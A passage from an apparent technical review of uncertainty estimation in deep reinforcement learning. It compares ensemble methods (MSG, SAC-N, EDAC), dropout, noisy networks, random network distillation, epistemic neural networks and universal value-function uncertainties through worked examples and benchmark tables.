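For example, suppose all rewards are 0 and γ = 0.5. Two recorded transitions lead to states u and v, where the networks' leftover terms have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Suppose also that lowering the target for the transition into v by 1 raises the prediction at u by 1, and that the targets don't otherwise affect the predictions at u and v. The shared target for the transition into v is 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1.5, so the mean prediction at u rises to 1.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 gives a "lower bound" of 0.5, which is higher than the estimate of 0 obtained without subtracting any standard deviations. With independent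 targets, the mean at u stays at 0. If the leftover terms are independent, the standard deviation at u is √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8, so the bound is −1.8.

Shared targets can also penalize uncertainty too heavily. When all the weights in M are positive, the shared target adds up the standard deviations at each step, as some exploration bonuses do, and its penalty is at least as large as the penalty from independent targets.

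Ghasemipour and colleagues ran simulations to check that bonuses can occur outside hand-picked cases. They used linear value functions, for which the same formulas hold, with 30-dimensional states and actions and γ = 0.5. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, with states, actions and rewards drawn from normal distributions. The evaluated policy repeated the previous recorded action in each next state. They generated 1,000 datasets and excluded cases in which learning might diverge. In 221 runs, the shared target gave at least one state-action pair a bonus instead of a penalty.

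This proves that the flaw is possible but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice, since 25 random transitions are very few for 60-dimensional inputs. In another toy problem, a walk along a line with a gap in the data, shared targets gave a bound that looked about right. The infinite-width theory also describes real networks imperfectly. In networks widened to 32,768 units under the theory's assumptions, the spread almost disappeared. It remained under a different parameter scaling that lets wide networks learn features from the data. Even with independent targets, the formula guarantees only that the bound is no higher than the ensemble's mean, which may itself be too high.

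### Results on offline benchmarks

The practical algorithm, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), trains each value network on its own targets. It then trains the policy to maximize the networks' mean value minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. An optional term, weighted by α, lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those in the dataset.

Its clearest success was on the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs, and it is rewarded only at the goal. The scores below are roughly percentages of successful attempts. Implicit Q-learning was the previous best method.

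| Maze and dataset | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Switching to shared targets changes only two lines of code, but the shared-target versions failed completely on these mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 networks. This supports the theory, although the experiment did not show that negative penalties caused the failure.

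On easier tasks with simulated running robots, increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 networks made no noticeable difference to MSG. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the data, which resemble demonstrations to copy and leave little need to combine different runs. The shared lower bound did worse on these tasks than a single network. A shared minimum, in which every network trains toward the lowest of the networks' estimates, matched MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 it became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

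An ensemble alone was not always enough for MSG, which sometimes needed the extra term, especially when the dataset contained only expert behavior. Networks trained without examples of bad actions have little basis for predicting how bad those actions might be. The team also chose the best settings for each task by running the trained policies in the simulator, which someone using offline RL in practice may not be able to do.

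Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ensemble designs that need less compute than independent networks: separate heads on shared layers, a single network with several inputs and outputs, and Batch Ensembles, whose members share weight matrices but rescale them individually. All three worked on the running robots, where Batch Ensembles did best, as in supervised learning. In the mazes, all three failed with most settings. Bootstrapped DQN used a design similar to the first on Atari, so sharing layers may leave members independent enough for exploration but not for offline learning.

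### High returns with a shared target

Other researchers have had excellent results with shared targets. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, modified soft actor-critic, which normally uses two value networks, to use N of them. Leaving out the entropy bonus, every network in SAC-N has the same target:

y = r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a′)

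If the networks' values at (s′,a′) are like independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of two is on average 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten is 1.5 below, and the lowest of 500 is about 3.0 below. Adding networks therefore makes the agent more cautious, even if it doesn't improve the estimate of the spread.

Across 18 datasets from the running robots, SAC-N averaged 84.5 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Ordinary soft actor-critic averaged 16.2, and conservative Q-learning, which directly lowers the values of actions outside the dataset, averaged 73.7. But SAC-N needed between 200 and 500 networks on the datasets for the one-legged hopper, compared with five or fewer on some others.

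An and colleagues traced the need for large ensembles to networks whose values are too similar for actions near those in the dataset. Suppose two networks give a dataset action the same value, but their values rise from there with slopes of 1.0 and 1.1. At a distance of 0.5 from that action, they differ by only 0.05, so taking the minimum hardly penalises the unfamiliar action. With slopes of 1 and −1, they would differ by 1. The team's second algorithm, EDAC, adds a training penalty for similar slopes. It averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks.

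These results don't contradict the maze experiments, because An and colleagues tested on running robots and a robotic hand. But a high return may not be evidence of good uncertainty estimates. An offline penalty can succeed by keeping the policy near actions that the data support, even if the penalty is the wrong size. With ten networks on one dataset, An and colleagues found that values varied more for random actions than for recorded ones. The spread therefore carries some information, although random actions are an easy case.

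These methods seem to work as adjustable caution rather than as measurements of ignorance. A shared target removes much of the disagreement that comes from later states, so the remaining disagreement does not measure uncertainty about the value. EDAC trains its networks to disagree around every recorded action, so a large difference there can reflect the strength of the training penalty as much as a lack of data. If MSG's standard deviations were accurate and the errors normal, a value would be at least four standard deviations too high only about once in 30,000 cases, so an agent would rarely need MSG's multipliers of 4 and 8. Testing the uncertainty estimates themselves would require comparing them with actual value errors.

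The shared minimum also discards information about how the values of different actions are related. Suppose one network assigns two actions values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for each action, although choosing between the actions with equal probability is worth 0.5 under either network. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N by using sets of plausible value vectors, each with one entry per action, which can preserve these relationships.

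### When diversity harms learning

Networks that differ from one another are useful for measuring uncertainty, but they can be worse at the task. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten on 55 Atari games and four simulated robots, and compared individual members with a single agent trained on the same total amount of data. The members did worse on most of the games and on three of the four robots.

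Letting the members vote on each action recovered much of the loss, and sometimes more than all of it. In most games where Bootstrapped DQN with voting beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in those games came from voting, not from better exploration. The gains on Atari are therefore weak evidence that disagreement among the members led the agent to informative states.

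Ensemble members probably do worse than a single agent because each produces only a tenth of the data it learns from. Lin and colleagues tested this by training two agents on identical batches, with one agent controlling 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse than the first, and the gap was about as large as the one between an ensemble member and a single agent. It was also larger in the games where ensemble members did worse. Since both agents had the same data, the difference must come from learning on episodes that mostly followed another policy.

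This makes disagreement harder to interpret, because members that learn poorly from each other's episodes may disagree even about states for which the shared memory holds plenty of data. Lin and colleagues measured scores, not the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates, so how often this happens is unknown.

Simple fixes had mixed results. A larger replay memory helped on some robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved individual members but reduced diversity, and with it the benefit of voting. Training each member to also learn the other members' value functions reduced the harm while keeping separate policies.

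### What an ensemble costs

The price of an ensemble depends on the size of its networks and on how well the hardware runs them in parallel. On a single graphics card, An and colleagues measured the time for 1,000 training steps and the memory used on a hopper dataset:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, 2 networks | 21.4 s | 1.3 GB |
| Conservative Q-learning | 38.2 s | 1.4 GB |
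| SAC-N, 500 networks | 44.1 s | 5.1 GB |
| EDAC | 30.8 s | 1.8 GB |

SAC-N used 250 times as many value networks as soft actor-critic but took only about twice as long, because the networks were small and ran in parallel. Ghasemipour and colleagues found a much larger slowdown with their own code and hardware, where 64 separate networks trained at 11% of the speed of one. Sixty-four heads on shared layers trained at 88% of the speed of a single network, but this was one of the designs that failed in the mazes. The team also tested MSG on a benchmark where competing methods used networks about 60 times larger, and kept its own networks small because an ensemble of large ones would have needed many devices. MSG matched or beat those methods on every task except one with a running humanoid, which seemed to require the larger networks.

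Work published in 2026 still treats the computation that ensembles require as a main obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the separate networks with a single network that has several inputs and outputs. This design is related to one that failed in the mazes. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an ensemble on artificial rewards and uses its prediction errors as an exploration bonus. It updates only one member per step, so each step takes twice the computation of an ordinary agent regardless of the ensemble's size. But the bonus fades more slowly with a larger ensemble, so the size of the bonus depends on the number of networks as well as on what the agent has seen. Universal value-function uncertainties, the method of Zanger and colleagues, avoids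 training an ensemble.

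## Can one network replace an ensemble?

Ensemble methods train many networks to measure how much their outputs differ. An alternative that takes less compute is to build randomness into a single network, run it several times on the same state and measure how much its outputs vary.

### Random units and noisy weights

Dropout switches off each unit of a network with a fixed probability at every training step, which keeps units from relying too much on each other. Gal and Ghahramani argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that leaving dropout on after training gives an estimate of uncertainty. They showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting a simple distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. An agent could then treat each random pattern of dropped units as a sample from a posterior.

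The objection to dropout is that the spread of its outputs need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Suppose a network has one unit, which outputs w when it is on and 0 when it is off, each half the time, and every observed reward is 1. The average squared error is ½(w − 1)² + ½(0 − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The trained network therefore outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 0.5, whether it has seen one reward or a million. If the network instead sums the outputs of 99 such units, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1, but it still depends on the size of the network, not the amount of data.

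The proof assumes a fixed dropout rate. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the rate from the data, but there is no guarantee of how quickly its distribution approaches the posterior.

Noisy networks replace a weight with μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise, and train both μ and σ, which sets the amount of noise, to reduce the TD loss. For a network with one such weight and a target y, the expected squared error is (μ − y)² + σ². With a step size of 0.01, each training step multiplies σ by 0.98, so 100 steps reduce it from 1 to 0.13. This happens whether the agent trains 100 times on one transition or once on each of 100 transitions, although a posterior would be much wider in the first case. In larger networks, noise can also persist in weights that barely affect the predictions on recorded data.

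Bootstrapped targets cause a further problem, which *Randomized Prior Functions* also describes. Suppose the agent in the corridor correctly gives the untried exit a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The target for stepping from s₂ to s₃ then has a mean and standard deviation of 0.45. If the agent draws its prediction independently of the target, from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

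(μ − 0.45)² + σ² + 0.45²

Training reduces this by setting σ to zero, so the agent becomes certain about s₂ while remaining ignorant about the exit. Ensembles with separate targets avoid this problem.

Dropout also did badly in practice. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared several uncertainty methods on bsuite, the benchmark that includes Deep Sea. Dropout and an ensemble without prior functions both performed about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network.

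### Measuring novelty

Other methods measure how unfamiliar a state is. Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016 for environments where an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. The agent trains a density model ρ, which assigns a probability to each state, by minimising −log ρ(s) over the states it visits. Let ρ(s) be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′(s) the probability afterwards. If the model simply counted N visits to s among n visits in total, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

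N̂(s) = ρ(s) [1 − ρ′(s)] / [ρ′(s) − ρ(s)]

For example, if the probability rises from 0.2 to 3/11, the pseudo-count N̂ is 2, because the frequency of a state visited twice in ten steps would rise by the same amount after one more visit. The agent then receives a bonus roughly proportional to 1/√N̂.

A density model learns which states look alike, but not which ones have related values. *Randomized Prior Functions* illustrates this problem using rewards that depend linearly on the action. In a one-dimensional version, an action x gives a reward of θx plus noise with variance 1, and the agent has tried x = 1 a hundred times. Its estimate of θ has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it knows the average reward of the untried action x = 2 to within about 0.2. But a density model trained only on x = 1 may assign x = 2 a probability close to zero, which produces a large bonus for an action the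 agent has little left to learn about.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no density model. A network g with random, fixed parameters assigns arbitrary outputs to every input x, which can be a state or a state-action pair. A second network u learns to copy them on the agent's data:

L = ½ Σ [ u(x) − g(x) ]²

The remaining squared error, [u(x) − g(x)]², is the novelty signal. It is small for familiar inputs, where u has learned to match g, and usually larger elsewhere. Because g is deterministic, random rewards don't keep the error high.

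For years, random network distillation, which trains a network u to copy a fixed random network g, was a heuristic without a clear statistical meaning. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) found one for infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. In such networks, training changes the starting function in a fixed, linear way, and it changes the gap between u and g in the same way. Since u and g are independent at the start, their gap initially has twice the variance of a single network. After training, half the squared gap therefore equals, on average, the variance of an infinite ensemble trained on ordinary labels for the same inputs. By changing the function that u has to copy, Zanger and colleagues could also make the gap a sample from an exact Bayesian posterior, centred on zero.

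In a simulation with ten training points, the difference between the RND error and the ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider. The proof assumes a fixed dataset, but an exploring agent keeps adding to its data. The proof also does not cover feature learning, in which networks of ordinary width change their internal representations during training.

### Novelty now and ignorance later

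Even in the ideal case, RND matches only the variance of an ensemble that predicts something immediate, such as the next reward. In the corridor, the agent has stepped forward from s₁ hundreds of times, so the RND error there is close to zero. The value of that step still has a standard deviation of 0.405 because of the exit two steps later.

One remedy is to treat the error as a reward and train a second value function on it, so that TD learning carries novelty back to earlier states. This can fail in offline learning. The dataset contains no transition through the exit, which would earn a large bonus, and every recorded transition has a bonus near zero, so the second value function can learn that there is no novelty ahead.

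Intrinsic reward priors address this by adding the local error directly to the second value function's output, including for actions absent from the data. If half the squared error at the exit is 0.25 and the rest of the output there is zero, TD learning passes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 back to s₂ and 0.2025 to s₁. The value at s₁ is higher than the correct variance of 0.164 because TD learning shrinks it by γ at each step, while variance should shrink by γ².

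### A random index as an extra input

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed a common description for networks that express uncertainty. An epistemic neural network takes an ordinary input x and a random index z, drawn from a fixed distribution, and outputs f(x,z). The variation of the output across values of z represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble fits this definition if z selects the member, and so does dropout if z selects which units to drop. The definition doesn't guarantee that the variation represents epistemic uncertainty accurately.

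One test is whether a network's predictions can distinguish an ambiguous question from one it hasn't learned to answer. Suppose a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of being labelled "duck". If the drawing is ambiguous, two people's labels will agree half the time. If everyone sees the same animal but the network hasn't learned which, the labels will always agree. An epistemic network can represent the second case by predicting "rabbit" for half the values of z and "duck" for the rest. Using the same z for both labels makes the joint prediction correct, although the prediction for each label alone is 50/50 in both cases.

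The difference matters for exploration. In an example from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, every action but one is known to give a reward of 0 or 1 at random with equal chance. The remaining action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A good agent tries that action once and learns whether to keep choosing it. An agent that uses only separate predictions for each reward can't tell it apart from the others, because every action has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1 on the next try.

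Osband and colleagues also designed the epinet, a small network that adds uncertainty to a larger one:

f(x,z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x),z) + prior(x,z)

Here φ(x) is a set of features from the base network, such as its last hidden layer. The prior part is a prior function, which the learned part is trained to cancel where there are data. The base network runs only once for each input, however many values of z the agent tries. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks.

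To use an epistemic network as a Q-function, an agent draws z at the start of an episode and follows f(s,a,z) until the end. The TD error uses the same index on both sides:

r + γ maxₐ′ f(s′,a′,z) − f(s,a,z)

This carries uncertainty back from later states, as separate targets do in an ensemble. On bsuite, the epinet agent performed about as well as a large ensemble with prior functions while using orders of magnitude less computation. Only these two designs consistently solved large Deep Sea grids.

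Among the methods tested, those that made better joint predictions on artificial classification problems also tended to make better choices in a 1,000-action bandit, with a correlation of 0.73. For separate predictions, the correlation was −0.01. The epinet was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior function, so the agent first took 100 random steps in each environment to set that scale. An index alone doesn't keep the spread from collapsing between clusters of data, a problem that Diaz-Bone and colleagues address with their exploration agent, DEVOTE.

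### Recovering a made-up value function

Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), the method of Zanger and colleagues, adapts random network distillation to long-term value. It treats the fixed random network g as the value function of a made-up task and works out what the rewards of that task would have to be:

r_g = g(s,a) − γ g(s′,a′)

The action a′ comes from the policy under evaluation. A second network u then learns from these synthetic rewards by ordinary TD learning, with the loss

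L = ½ [ r_g + γu(s′,a′) − u(s,a) ]²

where the update treats the target as fixed. The estimate of the value's variance is half the squared gap, ½[u(s,a) − g(s,a)]². (Zanger and colleagues sometimes leave out the ½, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Write e for the gap u − g. Substituting the synthetic reward into the loss gives

L = ½ [ γe(s′,a′) − e(s,a) ]²

Training therefore requires only that each gap be γ times the next one. This is why the Bellman error did not reveal the value errors in the corridor. The correct values are known in the made-up task, so the agent can measure the errors that remain after TD learning.

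Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which the data contain only action a, never action b. The example here uses their discount factor of γ = 0.7, with three states and invented numbers. Action a leads from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃, and from s₃ to the end. The first policy always takes a, and the second takes a at s₁ and s₂, then b at s₃.

| State and action | g | u for "always a" | u for "b at s₃" | Size of gap for "b at s₃" |
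|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| s₂, a | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 0.70 |
| s₃, a | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| s₃, b | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

For the first policy, the synthetic reward at s₃ is 0.90, since nothing follows, and training sets u(s₃,a) to 0.90. At s₂ the reward is −0.30 − 0.7 × 0.90 = −0.93, so u becomes −0.93 + 0.7 × 0.90 = −0.30. At s₁ the reward is 0.81, and u becomes 0.81 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.60. The data cover the policy's whole path, so u recovers g at every step.

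The second policy takes b at s₃, where u still has its random starting value of −0.50. The reward for the step from s₂ is now −0.30 − 0.7 × 0.50 = −0.65, so u(s₂,a) becomes −0.65 − 0.7 × 0.50 = −1.00. At s₁, u becomes 0.81 − 0.7 × 1.00 = 0.11. The TD error is zero on both steps, but the gap of 1.00 at the untried action produces gaps of 0.70 at s₂ and 0.49 at s₁.

With a single random draw, u and g might start close together at the untried action by chance. UVU therefore gives both networks many output heads and averages the squared gap between them across heads. In the infinite-width theory, the standard error of the estimate is 141% of the true variance with one head and 6% with 512. Both networks also take a description of the policy as input, which is why the method is called "universal".

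### What the equivalence covers

Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the squared gap is on average exactly the variance of an ensemble of value networks trained by TD learning. The proof first finds the function that such a network learns:

f(x) = f₀(x) − K(x,X) [ K(X,X) − γK(X′,X) ]⁻¹ δ₀

Here f₀ is the network's random starting function, X is the list of recorded state-action pairs, X′ is the list of pairs that follow them, δ₀ contains the starting predictions minus their targets, and K is the neural tangent kernel. The gap between u and g follows the same formula with zero reward and again starts with twice the variance of one network. With M heads, the estimate also has the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate value networks.

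The result requires a fixed dataset and policy, infinitesimal training steps on all the data at once, and no separate target network. The matrix in brackets must also meet a condition that makes TD learning converge, and in practice it may not meet it, especially offline.

Matching an ensemble doesn't make UVU's estimate correct. In the one-state loop with γ = 0.9, training requires the gap e to satisfy e = 0.9e, so it goes to zero once the agent has recorded the step. But if the mean reward still has a variance of 1, the value has a variance of 100. UVU misses this uncertainty because its synthetic rewards contain none of the noise in the real ones, and it misses uncertainty about transition probabilities for a similar reason. It measures whether the data cover the policy's path but not whether the agent has seen each step often enough. An ensemble trained without resampling or added noise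 misses the same uncertainty.

Other researchers use similar theory to avoid ensembles. Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026), in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, derive an upper confidence bound for a TD-trained value function and show that a neural network can estimate it. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes contextual similarity distillation, which turns calculating ensemble variance into a regression problem for one network. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, estimate epistemic uncertainty using only as much compute as a single gradient computation, and get competitive results on a weather simulator.

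### Rejecting impossible tasks

The main test of UVU used GoToDoor, a grid world with four colored doors. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it opens the door of the color specified by the task, and then moves to a random place. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The offline dataset came from an agent that acted competently when the target door was on the south or west wall but followed a fixed random network when it was on the north or east wall.

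At the start of each episode, the trained agent could reject four of six colors, and then had to attempt one of the remaining two. It did best by rejecting tasks for which its own policy would depart from the data. Novelty in the starting state was not enough, because the dataset contained most combinations of states and tasks, though often with poor behavior. These are the average returns for three maximum grid sizes:

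| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| RND with intrinsic reward priors | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 with prior functions | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with prior functions | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with prior functions | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

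UVU scored slightly higher than the ensemble of 35 at grid size 8 and about the same at sizes 5 and 10, where their 90% confidence intervals overlap. It beat the ensemble of 15 on the two larger grids. RND without priors did worse than rejecting tasks at random, so its estimates were misleading as well as incomplete.

The UVU agent trained two networks, one for the real values and one for u, and ran the fixed network g alongside them. The largest ensemble had 35 value networks. Zanger and colleagues report that UVU took substantially less time to run, even though they ran the ensemble members in parallel. The 512 heads add some computation, but they share all the earlier layers. Sharing layers caused trouble for ensembles in the offline mazes, and GoToDoor is a much simpler environment, so it is uncertain how well UVU would do in the mazes.

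Networks of ordinary width gave good results, and making them wider helped UVU about as much as it helped the other methods. Every method's score is somewhat optimistic because it is the return of the best policy found during 100,000 training steps. The task also requires only a correct ranking of the six colors, so multiplying every uncertainty estimate by ten would not change the agent's choices.

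## What do deep networks do to uncertainty during training?

A method that is correct for infinitely wide networks can still fail when a network of ordinary size learns. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found three such failures in value networks with prior functions. Uncertainty disappears where there is no data, the prior functions disturb the rewards the network learns from, and the network gradually loses its ability to track changing uncertainty.

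### How confidence spreads

Training a network on one input also changes its predictions at inputs with similar gradients. The kernel formulas that Zanger and colleagues use for infinitely wide networks show how this affects an ensemble. Suppose that before training, the networks' predictions have a variance of 1 at every input, and that their predictions at a recorded input x̃ and a new input x have correlation ρ. Suppose also that raising the prediction at x̃ by 1 raises the one at x by k. Once every network fits the label at x̃, the variance at x is

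1 − 2kρ + k²

The remaining standard deviation is 0.87 if k and ρ are both 0.5, and 0.14 if both are 0.99. The formula doesn't include the label, so the networks will agree about x if they represent the two inputs similarly, even if the inputs' true values differ.

Learned features can make uncertainty estimates less reliable. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. For example, a driving network trained only on daytime scenes may learn features that ignore brightness. A night scene could then get almost the same features as a day scene, and an uncertainty estimate based on those features would be low.

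Some approximations can't represent doubt in a gap between clusters of data at all. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer of fixed ReLU units and independent random output weights Wᵢ. The variance of its output is

Var[y(x)] = Σ Var[Wᵢ] φᵢ(x)² + constant

Here φᵢ(x) is the output of unit i, which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is convex, and so is the sum. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the higher of its end values, so if the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them. Allowing the output weights to be correlated removed the problem in the experiment. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar contrast with data in five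 dimensions. Exact inference gave more uncertainty between clusters, while dropout and independent-weight approximations were often more confident there than at the data.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) tested several methods on points arranged in a ring with an empty center. The numbers below measure disagreement among ten sampled networks, in nats.

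| Method | In the hole | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 |

Vashishtha's method trains each network on randomly reweighted data plus 50 invented points, which have random labels and can lie anywhere in the square around the ring. The high disagreement between networks in the hole doesn't show that the uncertainty is the right size. The invented labels had a standard deviation of 1.5, although the true function stays between −1 and 1, and a smaller standard deviation would presumably have produced less disagreement.

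In reinforcement learning, real data can outweigh the invented data before the agent has found any reward. With n real transitions and a prior strength α, the invented data get an average weight of (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n), which is 0.00004 for α = 3 and 100,000 transitions. Vashishtha's agent therefore replaces n with a count that grows with the size of the TD errors, so transitions with small errors add little to it. On a 20-by-20 Deep Sea grid, the agent settled on the best policy after about 600 episodes, compared with 5,200 for an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions. Without invented data, it failed in all ten runs. But the invented rewards averaged 0.5 in a task where almost every real reward is zero or slightly negative, so the result may owe more to optimism than to good uncertainty estimates.

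Larger models may also disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) showed that when each member of an ensemble is the average of a group of models, disagreement between members shrinks toward zero as the groups grow. The average of 100 independent predictions has a tenth of the standard deviation of one prediction, even if none of them is accurate. A very large network may behave somewhat like such a group, which would fit Ghasemipour and colleagues' finding that spread nearly disappeared in very wide networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph networks made very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

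Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can depend on the training procedure instead of the missing knowledge. When training fits a fixed dataset exactly, the ensemble variance at a new input x is

α² ‖x⊥‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and x⊥ is the part of x that points in directions absent from the data. Training never changes the weights in those directions. Suppose all the data lie along the first axis and x is (0.6, 0.8). The variance is 0.64 if α = 1 and 0.0064 if α = 0.1, although the data are the same.

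Networks trained across many related problems can fail in the opposite way, by all learning the same correct answer. If the evidence leaves a yes-or-no question open, each network correctly predicts 50%, so they don't disagree, even where a single observation would settle it. Young also points out that more data of the same kind may never reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the corridor, another thousand walks between s₁ and s₃ would provide no information about the exit.

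### Priors with a chosen length scale

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning, and most later work used random ReLU networks. In a regression test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, these networks were too close to straight lines to keep the spread from collapsing between clusters. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) gives a more general explanation. The bends of a random ReLU network concentrate around the origin, so the correlation between its values at two inputs depends on where the inputs are as well as the distance between them. Periodic activation functions can make the correlation depend on distance alone, and uncertainty then returns to its original level away from the data.

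Diaz-Bone and colleagues built such a prior from m random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

They drew each phase bᵢ evenly between 0 and 2π, and each frequency ωᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. With many waves, the correlation between the prior's values at two inputs a distance d apart is close to

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ thus sets how far confidence spreads. If an ideal learner with this kernel has one observation on each side of a gap, its standard deviation in the middle of the gap is 17% of the prior's when the gap is one length scale wide, 59% when it is two wide, and 98% when it is four wide.

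The team also tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets. Using a method from Foong and colleagues, they sorted each dataset by one input variable, removed the middle third and trained on the rest. AUROC here measures how well the spread separated familiar inputs from removed ones with unusually large errors.

| Ensemble | Average AUROC | Average correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
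| No prior functions | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

Fourier priors were the best at recognizing inputs from the gap, but the plain ensemble's spread tracked error size more closely. This may be because the networks that cancelled the priors were not trained on the labels. Their spread could depend only on where the inputs were, while ordinary ensemble members can also disagree where the function is hard to fit. Fourier priors with ℓ = 0.5 did raise the correlation between spread and error on an artificial curve, from 0.41 to 0.68. But that curve came from a Gaussian process with the same kind of kernel, so the prior's assumptions about smoothness were close to correct.

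### How the prior leaks into the reward

Even a prior that works well in regression disturbs TD learning. As in the ensembles with prior functions, a trainable part f that is added to a fixed prior g learns from an altered reward:

r̃ = r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

UVU uses the same two added terms with opposite signs as its synthetic reward and trains on them alone, whereas here they are mixed with the real reward.

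If learning is exact, the added terms do no harm. Write gₜ for the prior's value t steps into the future. The discounted sum of the added terms along a path is

(γg₁ − g₀) + γ(γg₂ − g₁) + γ²(γg₃ − g₂) + … = −g₀

Every later value of g is added once and subtracted once, so only −g₀ remains. The trainable part therefore learns Q − g, and adding g back gives Q. The table shows this for the corridor with a known exit reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and invented prior values.

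| Step | g | Altered reward | f | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from s₁ | 0.50 | −0.77 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Forward from s₂ | −0.30 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Forward from s₃ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The added terms have the form of potential-based shaping, a method of speeding up learning with extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that such rewards lead to the same updates as starting the Q-values at g. The equivalence holds only if the learner with extra rewards and the learner with initialized Q-values have the same experience, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict.

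A neural network has to approximate −g at every recorded state and action while it also learns the real values. Any error it leaves at (s′,a′) enters the target for (s,a), and from there the targets for earlier steps. Because g is random and has nothing to do with the reward, the added terms act like noise. If g has a variance of 1 and its values at successive steps have correlation ρ, the variance of the added terms is

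1 + γ² − 2γρ

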